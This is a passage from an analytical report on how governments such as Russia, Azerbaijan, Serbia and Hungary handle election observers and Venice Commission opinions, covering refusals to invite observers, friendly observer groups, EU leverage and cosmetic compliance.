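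Outsiders can therefore still learn a good deal about an election that ODIHR does not observe. Much of the information comes from Russians who collect reports of pressure on voters, and one online map of violations listed about 217 cases of coercion and abuse of office. But these projects lack the kind of mandate that Russia once accepted for ODIHR. They also now have fewer people inside polling stations, because Russia has restricted who may observe there and Golos, the main citizen observer group, has dissolved under pressure.

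### What did refusal cost Russia?

Other governments reacted mildly in 2007. The OSCE reported that its chair, the Spanish foreign minister Miguel Ángel Moratinos, regretted the conditions and said there was still time to settle the matter. The United States issued a statement in support of ODIHR, and the EU Presidency (2008) did the same the following February. Russia faced criticism in Madrid but "emerged unscathed", according to RFE/RL, which is funded by the US government and so was unlikely to understate Russia's discomfort. Within a year ODIHR's new director was rebuilding relations with Moscow.

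Yet for years Russia acted as if openly refusing observers would harm it. It sent invitations in 2007 and 2008, however late, and insisted that the visas were ready. In 2021 it cited public health and said it was sorry that ODIHR would not come. Russia would not have needed these excuses if it had nothing to lose. It may have cared less about formal penalties than about its standing as a country that kept its agreements, which fits Marchesano's view that Russia wanted to be recognized as an equal.

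Russia had two possible reasons not to invite observers in 2024. The penalty for refusing may have disappeared, because Russia had already launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of Europe had expelled it, and Western governments had imposed sanctions far heavier than anything a missing invitation could bring. Condemnation had also become almost certain, because Russia was holding part of the vote in occupied Ukrainian territory, which ODIHR considers contrary to international law. The refusal alone therefore does not prove that the penalty had disappeared. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a government that is sure to be condemned loses 8 by inviting observers and 4 by refusing them, so it refuses even if the penalty has not fallen.

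In 2026 Russia ignored ODIHR's request for a preliminary visit and then attacked its reputation, without claiming that anything had prevented an invitation. This lack of an excuse is better evidence, because Russia evidently saw little reason to share or shift the blame. The penalty from Western governments had probably been small since 2007 and close to nothing by 2024. Russia still wanted some foreigners at its polling stations, so it still cared how the election looked to everyone else.

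### Belarus, Georgia and the United States

Belarus stopped inviting OSCE observers before Russia did. In the 2000s, Belarus and Uzbekistan had both used late invitations and late visas against ODIHR. Belarus then failed to invite ODIHR in time for its 2020 presidential election, a year before Russia's cap of 50 observers. It held its February 2024 parliamentary election without inviting the OSCE, a few weeks before Russia did the same. Its stated reasons have long been close to Russia's. Around the time of the Madrid meeting, the Belarusian Foreign Ministry blamed the dispute on other states' "persistent unwillingness" to agree on common rules for observers.

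Georgia's case looks more like Russia's in 2007. Its government invited ODIHR to the local elections of 4 October 2025 less than a month beforehand, and ODIHR's *Invitation from Georgia less than a month before elections* (2025) said this left too little time for meaningful observation. Georgia had sent timely invitations to its five previous rounds of local elections, from 2006 to 2021, so it knew how much notice ODIHR needed. In 2007 ODIHR had tried to put a mission together at similar notice, but this time it declined at once. The Copenhagen promise is weaker for local elections, and the Georgian government could say that it had sent an invitation anyway. The government had more reason to avoid observers because ODIHR had reported widespread intimidation of voters at the parliamentary election a year earlier. It also had less to gain from pleasing them, since it had put off talks on joining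 the European Union after that election.

The United States stopped inviting observers without first restricting them. According to ODIHR (2026), the OSCE had observed 12 American federal elections since 2002, and the midterms of November 2026 were the first in that period without an invitation. Nothing suggests that the United States was copying Russia. But in 2007 it had been ODIHR's strongest defender, and Nicholas Burns, then a senior State Department official, had called Russia's restrictions unprecedented. Russian officials, who were already complaining that ODIHR had sent only 16 monitors to an American election, can now add that the United States did not invite it in 2026.

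## How have Azerbaijan and others discredited observers without shutting them out?

Azerbaijan has usually let ODIHR observe its national elections, but it has also made sure that many other foreign observers were there to contradict ODIHR. According to *Disgraced*, a report by the European Stability Initiative (ESI), a Berlin think tank, almost 1,300 international observers from 50 organisations came to the presidential election of 9 October 2013, and 49 of those organisations, all but ODIHR, praised the vote. That count is slightly unfair to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, which had signed ODIHR's critical statement.

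OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Azerbaijan, Presidential Election, 9 October 2013* (2013) records that the OSCE's observers watched voting at 1,163 of 5,454 polling stations and saw clear signs of ballot-box stuffing at 39 of those they visited. They rated 58 per cent of the counts they watched as bad or very bad, up from 23 per cent in 2008. Ilham Aliyev, president since 2003, won a third term with 84.5 per cent of the vote.

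Many people outside Azerbaijan heard about the election because an official smartphone app for following the count displayed results the day before the vote, with Aliyev on 73 per cent. Fox News' *Azerbaijan declares president's re-election a day before the vote* reported that the election commission had announced the winner. However, *App-Gate and Azerbaijan's Presidential Election* (Aslanov, 2013) explains that the screenshot of the results covered a single constituency, with about 11,000 votes for Aliyev. The developer said it was a test using data from earlier elections and surveys. That may well be true, so the app is much weaker evidence of fraud than the counts that observers watched.

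### Two press conferences in one hotel

The heads of the observer delegations had two days to agree on a joint statement. ODIHR sent them its draft on 7 October, in sealed envelopes. By ESI's account, two of them objected to its tone without disputing particular facts: Robert Walter, a British MP who led the delegation from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), and Pino Arlacchi, an Italian who led seven members of the European Parliament. Walter proposed that ODIHR publish its campaign findings separately and that everyone issue a joint text about election day. ODIHR refused because this would have separated the voting from the intimidation and media bias that came before it.

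PACE and the European Parliament then held their own press conference in the same hotel as ODIHR's, less than two hours before it. They said they had seen a "free, fair and transparent" process around election day. At ODIHR's press conference, Michel Voisin, the French MP who coordinated the OSCE's short-term observers, read out the critical statement. Pro-government journalists shouted until ODIHR's spokesman ended the event. Later that day, Voisin announced he fully endorsed the other delegations' conclusions.

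Walter (2013) defends the favourable verdict in *Observation of the presidential election in Azerbaijan (9 October 2013)* but includes evidence against it. PACE members met voters who wanted written proof for their employers that they had voted. PACE members also saw errors in several counts, and in one set of results, reportedly from a military unit, every vote was for Aliyev.

Some of the disagreement could have been honest. Doris Barnett, who led the OSCE parliamentarians, said that the seven polling stations she visited had left a very positive impression. Observers rated the voting negatively in 12 per cent of cases, so a person who visited seven stations at random would have had about a 41 per cent chance (0.88⁷) of seeing nothing seriously wrong. Chance is less likely to explain a favourable view of the counts. If 58 per cent of them were bad, a delegation that watched five at random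 would have had about a 1 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones, but few short-term visitors stay for the count.

The government took advantage of the split. Azerbaijan's Central Election Commission declared that ODIHR "has isolated itself" from the other organisations. Two weeks after the election, the full European Parliament voted to accept ODIHR's conclusions over those of its own delegation, but Azerbaijani media had already reported the delegation's praise.

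### Caviar diplomacy

Azerbaijan had been cultivating PACE members for years. Its political prisoners had been on PACE's agenda since it joined the Council of Europe in 2001, and its representatives tried to soften PACE's criticism through a practice known as "caviar diplomacy". Malay Mail (2018) lists caviar, carpets and stays in luxury hotels in Baku among the alleged bribes. ESI described the practice in its 2012 report, *Caviar Diplomacy*.

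The most important vote, on 23 January 2013, was on a resolution about political prisoners by Christoph Strässer, a German member. Azerbaijan had refused Strässer a visa three times. In the debate, Walter criticised him for reaching his conclusions before trying to go there. PACE rejected the resolution by 125 votes to 79, and ESI reports that the turnout of 224 members was a record for any PACE vote. Luca Volontè, an Italian who had led the centre-right group in PACE, allegedly received large sums from Azerbaijan to influence the outcome, according to Agence Europe's *External investigative group tasked with examining allegations of corruption has its mandate*.

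Azerbaijan is unlikely to have bought this result one vote at a time. Even a tie would have required 23 opponents of the resolution to switch sides, and investigators later found corruption by only a few members. Paying a group leader, who could influence how dozens of colleagues voted, would have been cheaper. Members also gave political reasons for voting no. ESI's *Azerbaijan debacle* quotes Şaban Dişli of Turkey, who complained that many other countries had political prisoners too, and Agustín Conde of Spain, who said the report would help terrorists. Both were on the list for PACE's observer delegation that October, which Walter led. A delegation can become one-sided like this without bribery, because members volunteer for countries that interest them.

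PACE agreed to an independent investigation only in 2017, after pressure from campaigners, national delegations and 64 of its own members. Three former judges reported in April 2018. *Follow-up to the report of the Independent Investigation Body* (De Sutter, 2018), written for PACE, calls the allegations "now indisputable". The judges concluded that three former members had engaged in "activity of a corruptive nature", but they could not prove that a coordinated network existed. EUobserver's *'Strong suspicion' of corruption in Council of Europe assembly* reports that they also had a "strong suspicion" about Pedro Agramunt, a former president of PACE. Agramunt had been on PACE's pre-election visit to Baku in September 2013.

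Criminal courts took even longer. In January 2021 a court of first instance in Milan convicted Volontè of bribery and sentenced him to four years in prison. In 2025, more than a decade after the vote on political prisoners, a court in Munich convicted Eduard Lintner, a former German member of PACE, of bribery on Azerbaijan's behalf and gave him a suspended sentence.

### Why politicians were easier to win over than ODIHR

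Arlacchi thought experts were the easier target. He said nobody had elected ODIHR's staff and they only wanted to be sure of their next job. Election experts do often work from contract to contract, but ODIHR, not the government they are observing, hires them again. Elected politicians answer to voters, but hardly anyone in Walter's rural English constituency would have chosen an MP for his views on Azerbaijan.

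Politicians also have more to gain from a foreign government's goodwill. Walter had led a British trade mission to Baku in 2011. The French senator Nathalie Goulet, who praised the 2013 election, represented a department where a foundation run by Aliyev's wife had paid to restore seven medieval churches. Neither fact proves corruption, and politicians normally take an interest in trade and local churches. But a monitor would be unwise to let people with such ties write its verdict.

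ODIHR's method probably protected it even more. To soften its findings on the count, somebody would have had to change the forms filled in by dozens of observer pairs or persuade the core team to ignore them. A parliamentary delegation without a systematic method could reach a favourable verdict if a few leading members agreed on the wording.

PACE has since tightened its rules. Members must now declare their interests every year, and PACE publishes the declarations online. It can also bar members from observing elections if they break the rules seriously or repeatedly.

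### From a capped mission to a break with PACE

After the 2013 election, a senior presidential official threatened to end relations with ODIHR unless it changed its methods. In December the authorities arrested the head of one of the main citizen observer groups. Azerbaijan also had the OSCE's Baku office reduced to a smaller project office and then, in 2015, closed. Before the parliamentary election that November, it refused to accept as many observers as ODIHR said it needed, and ODIHR cancelled its mission. PACE did send observers, and most of its delegation again gave a favourable verdict, so Azerbaijan got its endorsement without a critical ODIHR report beside it. Russia also limited the number of ODIHR observers in 2021.

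ODIHR returned for the presidential election of April 2018, and this time PACE's delegation joined in its criticism, ten days before the corruption investigators published their report. In January 2024 PACE refused to accept the credentials of Azerbaijan's members, partly because the government had not invited it to observe the presidential election that February. Azerbaijan then stopped taking part in PACE. It still invited ODIHR to the February election and to the parliamentary election in September, and ODIHR criticised both. The government kept inviting the observers who had always criticised it, but stopped inviting PACE after it became critical too.

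One possible reason is that Azerbaijan could quote favourable verdicts from other foreigners. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a cheating government would refuse observers only if the chance of condemnation exceeded 78 per cent. If favourable verdicts reduce the harm condemnation does to the government from 8 to 5, that limit rises to 93 per cent. Such verdicts make ODIHR's criticism less damaging, but they may also help to keep ODIHR in the country.

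### Friendly observer groups

These verdicts often come from friendly observer groups, foreign missions whose endorsements of flawed elections give the government something to cite. Some are from international organisations, such as the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics that sent 276 observers to Azerbaijan in 2013. Others are small associations with impressive names. Lintner ran a German-Azerbaijani friendship society that paid for business-class flights and lodging for a 36-member "German Election Observation Group". *Der Spiegel*, quoted by ESI, described the society as essentially a lobbying group funded by Azerbaijan. National politicians also came, including a three-person delegation from the Italian Senate, whose head praised women's involvement in the election although all ten candidates were men.

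Russia relied on similar guests for its September 2026 parliamentary elections, to which it did not invite ODIHR. The speaker of its upper house invited delegations from the parliaments of CIS and BRICS countries, the Arab Parliament and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, according to IPA CIS's *Preparations Begin for International Observation of Russia’s Parliamentary Elections* (2026). In January the ruling party, United Russia, had announced its own "network of professional international observers", to be built through agreements with foreign parties, starting with the Serbian People's Party, according to EPDE's *Putin’s Party to Institutionalize Fake Election Observation Ahead of 2026 Duma ”Elections* (2026). EPDE, which campaigns for independent observation, calls such networks influence operations, and a party that picks the observers of its own election at least has a conflict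 of interest.

Inviting lenient observers lets an autocrat appear to satisfy the norm of election observation at little risk. The political scientists Debre and Morgenbesser called this "mock compliance" in 2017, using cases from Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Egypt. Governments can also invite strict observers alongside lenient ones. Daxecker and Schneider's *Who Invites Whom* found that leaders with a history of flawed elections, and countries that depend heavily on aid, were more likely to have a mix of the two.

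*Zombies Ahead* (Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) provides the most complete data. It covers 1,067 national elections held between 2000 and 2020, with or without observers, but excludes long-established rich democracies. It identifies 141 organisations that sent observers, and defines a monitor as low-quality, or a "zombie", if it is neither willing nor able to report fraud. Zombie monitors attended 23 per cent of elections in 2000 and 39 per cent in 2020. The CIS was the most active, observing 87 elections, while the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that includes China and Russia, observed 42.

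Ties to Russia predicted the presence of low-quality observer groups better than how undemocratic a country was. A country that exported nothing to Russia had a 42 per cent chance of hosting at least one such group, compared with 60 per cent for a country that sent a quarter of its exports there. This is a correlation, and a shared Soviet past could explain part of both the trade and the invitations. But it suggests that many governments invite these groups to please a partner or fulfil a membership duty, not because they have fraud to hide. Botswana, for example, is a democracy and often hosts them.

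### Do people believe them?

Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, tested this by asking about 1,000 Kenyans to rate the integrity of an imaginary 2032 Kenyan election from 0 to 10. Those who read only that the opposition disputed the result gave it 5.1 on average. Those who also read a critical report from African Union or European Union observers rated it about two points lower. Some then read that the East African Community, which the study treats as a lenient monitor, had called the election free and fair. This made no difference on average, but it raised ratings among the incumbent's strongest supporters and lowered them among opponents.

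The researchers also put about 200 current and former US foreign policy officials through a simulated National Security Council meeting on the same election. Among these officials, the friendly report partly restored their view of the election and made them less inclined to punish Kenya, for example by suspending aid. Kenyans have strong opinions about their own politics, but an official in Washington may see two conflicting reports as a reason to wait.

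Friendly groups may have more influence on the public in Azerbaijan than this experiment suggests. Every Kenyan who read the friendly report had already read the critical one. In Azerbaijan, the government is widely considered to control all the national television channels, so many viewers may hear only the praise. Local trust also matters. Sunn Bush and colleagues cite a study in Tunisia in which Arab League observers did more for an election's credibility than better-equipped ones from the EU and the United States. They also cite evidence that protests are less likely when observers disagree about a flawed election than when they all condemn it. A friendly mission that convinces few people can therefore still benefit a government if it creates enough doubt.

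### Are rival missions just pluralism?

A government accused of hiring friendly observers can fairly reply that ODIHR is not the only body entitled to judge elections. The Copenhagen Document invites observers from any participating State, and people may reasonably trust a mission from their own region more than one ODIHR runs from Warsaw. A weak mission may also simply lack money or experience. One contributor to *"Zombie" election monitors*, an ACE Project discussion among election practitioners, would reserve the word "zombie" for groups formed only to discredit elections, and would encourage the rest to adopt international standards.

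Four tests help to tell a real second opinion from a friendly one:

- **Published method.** Outsiders should be able to see how a mission chose its polling stations and reached its conclusions. In 2020 the CIS published 10 pages on Azerbaijan's parliamentary election, and ODIHR published 42.
- **Length of stay.** ODIHR's experts reached Baku six weeks before the 2013 vote, while the main PACE delegation stayed for four days.
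- **Funding.** Observers should disclose who paid for their flights and hotels, and any business they have with the host.
- **Record of criticism.** Kelley classed a monitor as lenient if it criticised fewer than half of the highly problematic elections it observed.

A determined sponsor can imitate some features of credible observation, such as long-term observers. The CIS had 20 of them in Azerbaijan in 2013, and IPA CIS's *CIS Observer Mission for Russia State Duma Elections* (2026) promised long-term observation in Russia too. A record of criticism is harder to fake, because the observer group has to offend governments that its sponsors like. The CIS had endorsed disputed elections in Belarus, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan before it praised Azerbaijan's.

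An organisation's good reputation also doesn't guarantee that a particular delegation will do good work. Sunn Bush and colleagues identify low-quality monitors mainly by whether they have signed the 2005 Declaration of Principles. They rate PACE and the European Parliament, which had both signed it, as high-quality. The 2013 delegations from both bodies would still have failed the tests of method and length of stay, so it is safer to apply the tests to each mission.

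## How does the Venice Commission influence governments that need not obey it?

In February 2026 Greece changed its rules on non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that help migrants. The government did not ask the Venice Commission to review the changes. According to the Commission's *Greece* (2026), Elvira Kovács, who chairs the PACE committee that monitors whether Council of Europe members keep their commitments, requested an opinion in June. The Commission published an urgent opinion on 28 September.

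Greece can ignore the opinion, and governments ignore many such opinions. The Commission's influence therefore depends on who else uses its opinions and whether those people have money, votes or legal authority.

### From a request to an opinion

Most requests for opinions come from the state whose law is in question. National authorities requested 65 of the 88 opinions from 2018 to 2020, and Council of Europe bodies requested the other 23, according to *Evaluation of the European Commission for Democracy through Law (Venice Commission)* (Guasp Teschendorff, 2022), which the Council of Europe commissioned from outside consultants. Constitutional courts can also ask for help with a pending case. The Commission then explains how international law or other countries treat the issue, and leaves the decision to the court. By 2022 it had never turned down a request.

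The Commission's president chooses rapporteurs, usually two to five members, to write each opinion. Under criteria from 2018, they should know the subject and the country and come from different legal traditions. Members can volunteer, but outsiders don't learn why the president picks one volunteer over another. The rapporteurs normally spend a few days in the country, meeting ministers, judges, political parties and NGOs. An official in the secretariat assembles the draft, and the members discuss and adopt it at one of their four plenary sessions a year in Venice. The process usually takes two to three months.

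An urgent opinion takes two weeks to a month, and the Commission publishes it before the plenary has seen it. For example, Serbia's justice minister asked on 15 June 2026 for an urgent review of a draft law on the Judicial Academy. The rapporteurs finished on 16 July, but the plenary would not consider their text until October, according to the Venice Commission's *Serbia* (2026). One of the recommendations they followed up was to remove the justice minister from the academy's management board.

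### The members and the governments that appoint them

Many members are law professors or current and former judges. Governments are not allowed to instruct the members they appoint, but several people told Guasp Teschendorff's evaluation team that politics had influenced some appointments. Some members had also lost their seats after a change of government, although the statute is meant to prevent this. The evaluation proposed that a panel give governments confidential, non-binding advice on candidates, similar to the advice they receive on candidates for the European Court of Human Rights.

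A government that appoints a loyalist gains one vote out of about 60, so it could not soften an opinion without many allies. Experts from outside the Council of Europe have even less say, because under the statute that the Council adopted in 2002, they cannot vote on questions that its own bodies raise, which should include PACE's request about Greece.

Russia belonged to the Commission from 1996 until 2022, when it lost its membership along with its seat in the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia entry *Venice Commission*. The United States is leaving by choice at the end of 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Così la Commissione di Venezia ripara lo Stato di diritto* (2026).

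Agence Europe reported that the Commission's president, Marta Cartabia, regretted losing the experience of the United States, which had been a full member since 2013. The lost money should matter less, because members outside the Council of Europe pay only a third of the normal rate, and never more than a third of what a major contributor pays. Neither Russia nor the United States could stop the Commission's work by leaving, but either could block the OSCE's budget while a member of that organization.

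### Why access is easier than for election observers

Foreign lawyers can read a published law without being invited. Every reader sees the same text, so they don't risk missing part of the evidence, as election observers do with polling stations. The Commission's total budget in 2021 was €5.8 million, about a third of ODIHR's core budget in 2025.

The rapporteurs still want to visit, but a government that refuses to meet them mostly hurts itself, because they can write the opinion without hearing its side. When PACE's monitoring committee requested an opinion on Georgia's NGO laws, the ruling party could not prevent a sharply critical one, as Caucasus Watch reported in *Venice Commission Criticizes Georgia's Laws on NGOs*.

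The Commission reviews legal texts, which reveal little about how officials will use them. If a law lets a minister close an NGO under certain conditions, no lawyer can tell from the wording whether the minister will use it only against critics. The Commission cannot review secret instructions at all. Its opinions can also come too late. The Greek law was almost eight months old when the Commission published its opinion, and one respondent to Guasp Teschendorff's survey complained that important recommendations usually arrive after parliament has passed the law.

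### Serbia and €1.5 billion

The Commission has most influence when another body makes money or membership conditional on following its advice. In 2025, Serbian prosecutors, mainly from the organised crime office, opened several cases against senior members of the ruling party. In January 2026 parliament amended five laws on judges and prosecutors, on a proposal by the ruling-party MP Uglješa Mrdić. According to European Western Balkans' *Undoing the damage packaged as progress* (2026), the amendments allowed court presidents and chief prosecutors to be re-elected repeatedly and required the chief public prosecutor to obtain the justice minister's consent for international cooperation. They also ended the temporary postings of 11 prosecutors in the organised crime office.

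The EU then held back payments from a growth plan worth more than €1.5 billion to Serbia. It made no formal decision, but officials on both sides confirmed that Serbia had to amend the laws to get the money. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had said in March that the changes must follow the Venice Commission's recommendations, according to BTA's *European Commission Backs Serbia's EU Path, Urges Alignment with Venice Commission Recommendations* (2026).

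Serbia responded quickly to the urgent opinion that the Venice Commission published in April at the request of the speaker of parliament, Ana Brnabić. The justice minister set up a working group that month, and parliament held two public hearings in early May. In June the Commission found that the draft amendments fully met seven of its nine key recommendations (Tanjug, *Venice Commission welcomes Serbia's implementation of seven out of nine key recommendations*, 2026). Two of the 11 prosecutors did not get their posts back until a few days later. Cybercrime prosecutors still lacked enough independence from the Belgrade prosecutor's office, whose head many people consider an ally of the ruling party.

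Seven out of nine makes the reform look better than it was, because most of the amendments only restored the rules that Serbia had before January. Jovana Spremo, who coordinates a civil society group on Serbia's EU accession, said the government had "created, out of nothing, a problem on which it will now earn points". A monitor could avoid rewarding this by comparing the final law with the one in force before the disputed changes.

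The opinion and the money together probably reversed much of the damage. But better laws did not stop politicians from pressuring the people who apply them. A European Commission staff document (2026) cites the Venice Commission's favourable assessment but also reports that political pressure on Serbian judges and prosecutors had increased significantly.

Serbian prosecutors also helped bring about the changes. Lidija Komlen Nikolić, who heads their association, said the state complied only after professional associations had warned the public and the Venice Commission about flaws in the first drafts. Rapporteurs who visit for a few days need local lawyers to tell them what a clause will do in practice. In return, local lawyers get support from abroad that a government can't easily dismiss as party politics.

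### Judges and parliamentarians

A court can turn the Commission's advice into a binding ruling. In 2014 the Commission gave an opinion on lustration in Ukraine, meaning the removal of officials linked to a former regime. The European Court of Human Rights took the same view in *Poliakh and Others v. Ukraine* in October 2019, according to Guasp Teschendorff. The judgment bound Ukraine but came five years after the opinion. In Romania, the Constitutional Court annulled criminal law provisions as the Commission had suggested. The judges might have reached the same conclusions without the Commission's advice. A government that controls its constitutional court can also prevent that court from ruling this way.

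PACE used the Commission differently in Greece. A new Greek law punishes some migration offences more harshly if the offender belongs to a registered NGO, according to Aegean Boat Report's *Greece's New NGO Law Puts Frontline Human Rights Defenders At Risk* (2026). Under certain conditions, the migration minister can also remove an NGO from the register before a court has ruled on charges against one of its members. In March, another group of Council of Europe experts had already recommended repealing these provisions, according to the Council of Europe's *Georgia and Greece passed problematic laws for NGOs* (2026).

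PACE's monitoring committee reviews each country periodically, and it has called Greek democracy "firmly rooted and resilient". Its members are politicians from other countries who may know little about Greek asylum law. A Venice Commission opinion gives them a detailed legal analysis, which they can quote in resolutions and raise again at the next review. The committee has no funds to withhold, unlike the EU, which could withhold a billion euros from Serbia. A government that doesn't mind criticism therefore loses less by ignoring the committee than Serbia would have lost by ignoring the EU.

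If Greece changes its rules, it will be hard to know how much credit the Commission deserves. On 16 September, 12 days before the opinion came out, Greece's highest administrative court announced that the main rules of the NGO register breached constitutional and human rights standards. Two NGOs had brought the case more than five years earlier, according to *Loosening the grip on civil society in Greece* (Kriona Saranti and Mouzourakis, 2026).

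### Governments that want an opinion

Some governments ask for an opinion because they expect it to help them. In November 2026, North Macedonia's government decided to request an urgent opinion on a new model for the bar exam. SkopjeDiem's *Government Seeks Venice Commission Stance on Bar Exam Issue* (2026) reports that the rapporteurs were to meet political parties, student groups and the deans of five law faculties, and to watch demonstrations of the written and oral exams. The government said it wanted an independent assessment. It may have had doubts about the model, or wanted foreign approval to show to critics at home.

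According to de Visser (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of the Role of the Venice Commission*, the committee drafting Albania's constitution in 1998 sought the Commission's approval to give the text legitimacy and to counter a former president who was trying to discredit it.

This use of the Commission can do good, because a government that has publicly asked for a verdict will find it awkward to reject an unfavourable one. But the government can also quote the verdict selectively. After the June plenary, Brnabić said that Serbia had successfully defended at least three provisions that the public had criticised, according to Beta Briefing's *Serbian Speaker* (2026).

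### How often do governments follow the advice?

The Commission does not systematically check whether states implement its recommendations. Guasp Teschendorff's team used the Commission's progress reports to count the opinions that states were known to have implemented at least partly.

| Year | Opinions requested by national authorities | Of these, implemented | Opinions requested by Council of Europe bodies | Of these, implemented |
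|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 22 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 2019 | 18 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 2020 | 25 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 15 (23%) | 23 | 4 (17%) |

The true rates may well be higher, because the Commission does not hear about every reform and some laws take years to change. The evaluation concludes that the Commission is most effective when national authorities request the opinion. This is plausible, since a government that asks for advice is more likely to want it, but these figures are weak evidence for it. If states had implemented just two more of the opinions that Council of Europe bodies requested, that group would have had the higher rate. Those bodies also tend to ask about the most contentious laws, which governments would be reluctant to change no matter who requested the opinion.

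The Commission reported that 26 of its opinions in 2019 were reflected in national "legislation or debates", but it knew of only four from that year that states had implemented. A debate in which parliament rejected the advice would apparently count as a success under the first measure.

In a survey of people in member states who had dealt with the Commission, 23 per cent said their country had largely applied its recommendations and 27 per cent said it had done so to some extent. Only 5 per cent said it had not, but 29 per cent did not know. These answers are hard to reconcile with an implementation rate of about one in five, unless the Commission misses many reforms or respondents overstated how far their countries had complied.

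Respondents most often blamed the Commission's failures on political opposition. The evaluation likewise found that political will matters most, and that the EU and the International Monetary Fund add leverage when they tie membership or loans to an opinion. De Visser examines why governments seek the Commission's advice, and points to its independence, its eminent members and its luck in starting work as Central and Eastern European countries were writing new constitutions. De Visser also notes that most earlier studies were by the Commission's own members and described its work rather than evaluating it.

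### Four objections

De Visser mainly criticizes the Commission's "virtually unbridled flexibility and pragmatism". The article examines the Commission's advice to Iceland, Tunisia, Belgium and Hungary, and argues that the Commission needs firmer procedures and should identify more carefully the shared standards it applies. European constitutions differ widely, so an opinion has to explain why a provision is unacceptable and not merely unusual. If the explanation is weak, a government can dismiss the conclusion as the rapporteurs' personal preference.

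The Commission has since put more of its standards in writing. In 2016 it adopted a Rule of Law Checklist, which nine rapporteurs had spent three years preparing. PACE endorsed the checklist in 2017 and invited governments and parliaments to consult it whenever they consider legal reforms. The checklist is general, so it cannot settle every dispute about a particular clause. The Commission also publishes collections of its past advice by topic, which let a government check whether an opinion matches what the Commission told others.

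Another objection is that the standards shift depending on who is in power. Poland is a good test because the majority elected in 2023 wants to undo its predecessors' changes to the courts. Sadurski (2026), in *What the Oath-Taking Opinion Really Means*, praises the Commission for not insisting on strict compliance with existing laws in a dispute over swearing in new constitutional judges. Sadurski argues that the former rulers wrote some of those laws to keep power after losing an election, so obeying them to the letter would preserve the damage. But any new government could use this argument to set aside laws it dislikes.

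The Commission's advice on Poland's other judges suggests that it has not simply taken the new majority's side. Itziar Gómez Fernández, the Spanish member, describes the advice in CEPC's *Restaurar el Estado de derecho y preservar el pluralismo*. About 3,000 judges, some 30 per cent of the total, owe their posts to a judicial council whose independence European institutions have questioned. The Commission advised against a bill from the president to declare all these appointments valid. But it also holds that a flawed appointment does not by itself prove that a court lacks independence, so a government cannot simply dismiss all these judges.

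The short deadlines are harder to defend. Seven of the 20 opinions that the plenary adopted or endorsed in June and October 2026 were urgent, so other members could comment only after publication. By then a parliament may have voted and newspapers will have reported the conclusions, which makes it awkward for the plenary to change them. The best argument for short deadlines is that a slower opinion would often be useless, because governments in a hurry don't wait for the next session in Venice. The Commission could limit the damage by using the urgent procedure only when a vote is imminent. It had not published criteria for accepting requests when Guasp Teschendorff's team examined it.

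Nobody elected the Commission, so a parliament can fairly ask why foreign lawyers should judge its laws. The usual answer is that the Commission only gives advice and that each state chose to join. This is less convincing when the EU makes a large payment depend on the advice, which makes following it almost compulsory. But the EU, not the Commission, set this condition, and Serbia's parliament could have kept the January laws and gone without the money.

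## How did Hungary, Poland and Turkey comply on paper only?

In 2012 Hungary's parliament amended its new court laws after the Venice Commission criticised them. Until then, the head of court administration could pass over the best-ranked candidate for a judge's post. The amendments required her to get the consent of a council of judges first. But if the council refused, she could cancel the competition, and the best-ranked candidate still did not get the job.

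This is an example of cosmetic compliance, in which a government changes a law's wording or form to satisfy a recommendation but keeps the effect that the monitor criticised. Suppose the Commission advises that a minister should not be able to dismiss court presidents at will. The government could respond in four ways:

- **Partial compliance.** Parliament limits dismissals to three grounds, one of them too vague. The minister has lost some power.
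- **Open defiance.** Parliament keeps the law, and the government says that foreign lawyers have no business judging it.
- **Honest disagreement.** Parliament keeps the law and gives reasons that others can check, such as that a court already reviews every dismissal.
- **Cosmetic compliance.** Parliament abolishes the power to dismiss court presidents but lets the minister abolish their posts and create new ones under another title.

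*Defying the Commission* (Batory, 2016) examines how France, Hungary and Romania responded to pressure from the European Commission. It describes "creative" and "symbolic" compliance, which governments design to look like obedience while keeping their original aims. That intent is hard to prove, because a loophole may be a drafting mistake. The best evidence is usually what the government does after someone points out the loophole.

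Batory also explains that the European Commission may accept such changes because they let it keep its credibility while withdrawing from a conflict it considers not worth continuing. This works best when few people can see that little has changed in practice.

### Hungary's court laws

Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to write a new constitution without the opposition. The court laws that accompanied the constitution gave the president of a new National Judicial Office very wide powers. In March 2012 the Venice Commission found that no other European country had such a system and that it threatened judicial independence. Parliament passed amendments on 2 July, and PACE's monitoring committee asked the Commission to check them. The table draws on the resulting *Opinion on the Cardinal Acts on the Judiciary* (2012).

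| Problem | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| The office's president could pass over the best-ranked candidate for a judge's post | She needed the consent of the National Judicial Council, a body of judges | She could declare the competition unsuccessful if the council refused |
| One third of MPs could keep her in office after her term by blocking a successor | Her term ended on time and her deputy took over | She chose the deputy, whom the same third of MPs could keep in office |
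| She could move cases to other courts on a vague criterion | Transfers became an exception, and the council set principles for choosing the receiving court | Nobody set criteria for choosing which cases to move |
| A lower retirement age had removed about a tenth of all judges | The Constitutional Court annulled the lower age, but parliament did not change the law | The dismissals stood, and judges who won in court had to go through a new appointment process |

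The loophole in judicial appointments was probably not an oversight. Three Hungarian NGOs had described it while the amendments were still a bill, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Inadequate response to the Venice Commission’s criticism*. In September 2012 the office's president told the Commission's delegation that she would not need to cancel competitions, because the council would accept any well-justified change to the ranking. If she was right, she did not need the power to cancel them, and parliament could have removed it, as the Commission then recommended.

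She could no longer appoint her own choice, but she could still block other candidates, and someone who can keep blocking can often get her own choice in the end. For example, if her preferred candidate has a one-in-three chance of coming first in each competition (an invented figure) and she cancels whenever somebody else does, the probability that her candidate wins within three rounds is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent.

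In February 2021 a Hungarian appeal court was still dealing with a cancelled competition for a judge's post. Amnesty International Hungary (2022) reports that the court allowed the office's president to appoint the judge ranked first, ask the council to agree to another candidate, or cancel the competition with detailed reasons. A judge who ranked first and won in court could therefore still be denied the post.

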